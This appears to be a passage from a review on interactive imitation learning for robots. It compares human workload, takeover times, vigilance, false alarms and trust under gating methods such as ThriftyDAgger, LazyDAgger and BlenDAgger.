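A gate is most useful if it lets people do other work. Hoque and colleagues tested this with ThriftyDAgger and ten people aged 18 to 37, some of whom knew nothing about robotics. Each person supervised three simulated robots that had to place a ring over a cylinder.

With the three methods that call a person, participants played a memory game, turning over cards to find matching pairs, until they heard a chime. They then switched to the robot's screen and steered it until it no longer needed help. If several robots needed help, the requests waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants played no game and instead watched all three robots and decided when to intervene. Every session lasted 350 steps, and the table gives averages per session.

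| Measure | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Time spent steering | 533 s | 448 s | 415 s | 365 s |
| Total time | 793 s | 613 s | 610 s | 626 s |
| Tasks the robots completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

Participants found 58% more pairs with ThriftyDAgger than with LazyDAgger, and the robots completed 80% more tasks. The robots also did much better than with HG-DAgger, where participants had nothing else to do.

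People had roughly 165 seconds for the game with SafeDAgger, 194 with LazyDAgger and 260 with ThriftyDAgger, estimated by subtracting steering time from total time. That averages 7, 19 and 33 seconds of play per intervention. People found between six and eight pairs per minute of free time under all three methods, so ThriftyDAgger's higher game score came mostly from the extra time. SafeDAgger's frequent interventions don't seem to have slowed people's play.

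Participants tried HG-DAgger, SafeDAgger, LazyDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, then rated the mental demand and frustration of each from 1 to 5. Both ratings were lower for ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than for the other two. With HG-DAgger, participants found it cumbersome to keep track of three robots at once. SafeDAgger's gate spared them from watching the robots but left them about as frustrated. They made little progress in the game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar situations.

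The comparison would probably favour gates less if each person had only one robot, since HG-DAgger was hard partly because people had to follow three. Participants also gave their ratings from memory at the end. The card game stood in for work such as cooking or writing, but a player can leave a card game for a minute without losing anything, unlike someone doing that work.

### Less steering and shared control

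Some recent systems still need the operator to watch but reduce how much they have to steer. In *Easy-IIL*, the operator gives one demonstration, which a program adapts to new object positions. The program then supplies most of the demonstrations and corrections, while the operator watches and steps in only when failure is close.

Ten people rated two simulated tasks, and five of them also rated two tasks on a real robot arm. Average Raw TLX scores ranged from 25 to 38 with *Easy-IIL* and from 57 to 82 with the best of three standard methods. (The paper gives p < 0.01 for the difference. Five pairs of ratings can't produce such a value in the test it used, so the calculation must combine ratings in some way if it covers the real tasks.)

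Steering must have caused much of the strain, since people still had to watch. AGSA's results might suggest that watching is the main burden, but the tasks differ. Steering a robot arm through a precise grasp is harder than driving a simulated car with the arrow keys. The ratings also covered the whole process, and the standard methods required people to record all ten initial demonstrations themselves.

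Another approach is to share control during a correction instead of handing it over completely. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, mix the two actions:

executed action = (1 − α) · human action + α · robot's action

When the robot's share of control, α, is 0.25, a human command of 0.8 and a robot command of 0 produce a movement of 0.6. This share shrinks when the person pushes harder, when the two commands point in different directions, or when the robot is in an unfamiliar state.

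Sharing control can make a robot feel sluggish, so the researchers measured how long the robot took to come within 20% of the commanded direction and speed. In a simulated coffee task, the median was 0.15 seconds with HG-DAgger, which gives the person full control, 0.20 with *BlenDAgger* and 1.15 with a fixed half-and-half mixture. Adjusting α therefore let the robot respond almost as quickly as it did under a full takeover.

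Fourteen people with little or no experience of robot arms tried *BlenDAgger* and HG-DAgger on one of two real tasks, putting a can in a cupboard or scooping almonds into a bag. They worked faster with *BlenDAgger* and corrected the robot on fewer steps. The statistical test compared how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the methods differ and that they do not. For speed, the ratio was 13 to 1 in favour of a difference. For workload, measured with NASA-TLX, it was 0.54 to 1, too close to even to support either hypothesis.

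People also didn't notice every technical improvement. The robot's movement changed less abruptly at the start and end of corrections with *BlenDAgger*, but the evidence from their smoothness ratings favored no difference by about 4 to 1. Ease of control is therefore hard to judge from motor commands alone.

Inexperienced operators also supplied weaker training data. When Smith and colleagues trained the almond-scooping robot on participants' corrections, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to zero. *BlenDAgger* improved on the starting policy, but by less than it did with expert corrections.

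In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people steered a robot arm with a joystick and set the amount of assistance with a dial. More assistance weakened their sense of agency, the feeling of causing the arm's movements themselves. This result is a reason to let operators choose how much help they get, though designers of assistive robots often assume that people want more help whenever it improves speed or success.

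Operators also differ in how readily they step in. In *I3L*, three people with different levels of experience trained a robot to hang up a mug. In the first round, two controlled the robot for about 16% of the recording and the third for 35%. After three rounds, the cumulative shares had fallen to 12%, 15% and 20%. A single request rate or threshold is therefore unlikely to suit every operator.

### Taking over without having watched

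A person called in to help a robot has to work out how it got into trouble, which someone watching throughout would already know. In their account of LazyDAgger, Hoque and colleagues count this as part of the burden of a switch, along with interrupting other work and getting hold of the controls. They calculated how long a switch must take before LazyDAgger's fewer, longer interventions burden the person less than SafeDAgger's. The thresholds were 0, 4.3 and 7.6 times the length of a single action for three simulated walking and running robots, and 1.5 times for simulated fabric smoothing. They did not time people making the switch.

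*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take over from an automated car. The average take-over time was just under 3 seconds, and the averages of individual experiments ranged from less than 1 second to almost 20. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds.

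At ten actions per second, a 3-second takeover takes as long as 30 actions. Even if handing control back takes no time, the average switch takes as long as 15 actions, well above all of LazyDAgger's break-even points. By this measure, fewer and longer interventions are better for people who have to be called away from something else.

Three seconds is also longer than many gates allow. In the traffic cone example, the car travels at about 10 metres per second and the gate fires 15 metres before the cone, which leaves a person about 1.5 seconds to take over. Even a call at step 1, 25 metres from the cone, would leave only about 2.5 seconds. A gate that calls a person therefore has to fire much earlier than one that triggers an automatic brake.

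Driver response times apply only partly to robot training. Drivers in these experiments usually sit at the wheel, know how to drive and expect a request at some point. A robot operator may be across the room, may have to work out which of several robots needs help, and may need to pick up a 3D mouse. But a robot arm that has stalled beside a slot can usually wait. The driving figures therefore probably underestimate a distant operator's full response time, but response time matters less when nothing is about to break. An average is also the wrong basis for a safety margin, because many people take longer.

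Keeping the person on watch does not fully solve the problem, because attention fades. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The longest run with UniIntervene++ lasted 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for about 24 seconds of that time. Someone watching such a run for rare dangers has a job much like that of Mackworth's subjects, and has less to keep them alert as the gate improves.

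### False alarms and trust

Frequent alarms keep people busy, but if most are false, people answer later, check less carefully or switch the alarm off. Human-factors researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Learned gates are prone to it because danger is rare. In the earlier worked example, 19% of requests were warranted at first, but only about one in 40 were once the agent had become ten times safer. An operator who learns from experience would reasonably take each request less seriously, even though the remaining dangers are the ones the agent can't handle.

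False alarms may be especially harmful to trust when people can recognise them as repeats. SafeDAgger's participants complained about requests in nearly identical situations, and Cai and colleagues found that ThriftyDAgger kept asking for help on a straight road after AIM had stopped asking. Cai and colleagues conclude that the extra requests demand more cognitive effort, but they infer this from the number of requests, since their experts were neural networks.

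Operators can also trust a gate too much. If every request so far has been justified, an operator may take the absence of a request as proof of safety, even though the gate makes no request when it misses a danger. A stress questionnaire can't detect this problem, because an operator who trusts the gate too much feels relaxed. Detecting it would take a test in which the gate makes no request during some failures and researchers record whether the operator notices them. The studies of AGSA and ThriftyDAgger included no such test and reported no response times.

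### Giving people more time and fewer interruptions

One remedy is to warn people earlier. Zhang and Cho's additional SafeDAgger run predicted disagreement one second ahead, which is too little warning for most drivers in the takeover studies. Gates that carry values backwards through time can predict further ahead. With γ = 0.99, a warning signal keeps about 74% of its strength 30 steps before the event, or 3 seconds at ten steps per second. But the agent may correct its own mistake in that time, so earlier warnings tend to bring more false alarms, which make people less likely to trust warnings and respond to them.

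Pausing the robot avoids this trade-off. LazyDAgger is designed for tasks that can stop while control switches between the robot and the person. ThriftyDAgger's simulator waited for each key press when a person took over, and AGSA's participants could pause the car. Nobody in these studies had to understand a situation while it was getting worse, so the low anxiety and high success rates may not carry over to machines that can't stop. A robot arm can often hold still, but a moving car or a rolling ball can't. During a pause, the operator still has to work out what happened while the robot stands idle.

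Requests for a judgement, unlike requests for a takeover, can wait until the person has time. Delay also has a drawback, which *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) measured in a simulated home. Eighteen people tidied up objects and taught a household robot about them, such as who owned a cup and where it belonged. They either chose what to explain, answered the robot's questions afterwards, or answered questions through smart glasses while they worked.

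Overall workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People found it easier to keep track of what the robot still needed to know when the robot asked the questions. Questions during the task also meant they didn't have to recall the situation later, though some felt interrupted. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred questions during the task, while others wanted to finish the task before answering. Hu and colleagues conclude that people should be able to choose when to respond.

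AGSA could similarly collect its verdicts and comparisons at the end of a drive, using a short recording to remind the driver of the context. The gate would learn later and the review would take extra time, but the driver would no longer have to answer two questions with each takeover during the drive.

Limiting the number of calls is the most direct way to protect people's time. ThriftyDAgger lets the operator set a target rate for these calls, and Hoque and colleagues suggest lowering it at night, when fewer people are available, and raising it during training, when the robot is less capable. In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2022) studied the reverse case, in which an agent steps in to help a person in control. They trained agents under hard and soft limits on the number of interventions to preserve the person's experience.

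The difference between the two kinds of limit matters more when the calls concern safety. A soft limit penalizes each call, but the gate can still make another if the danger is serious enough. With a hard limit of ten calls, no person responds to the eleventh danger, however serious it is. A gate with a hard limit therefore needs a fallback for when its calls run out, such as stopping the robot until the operator is free.
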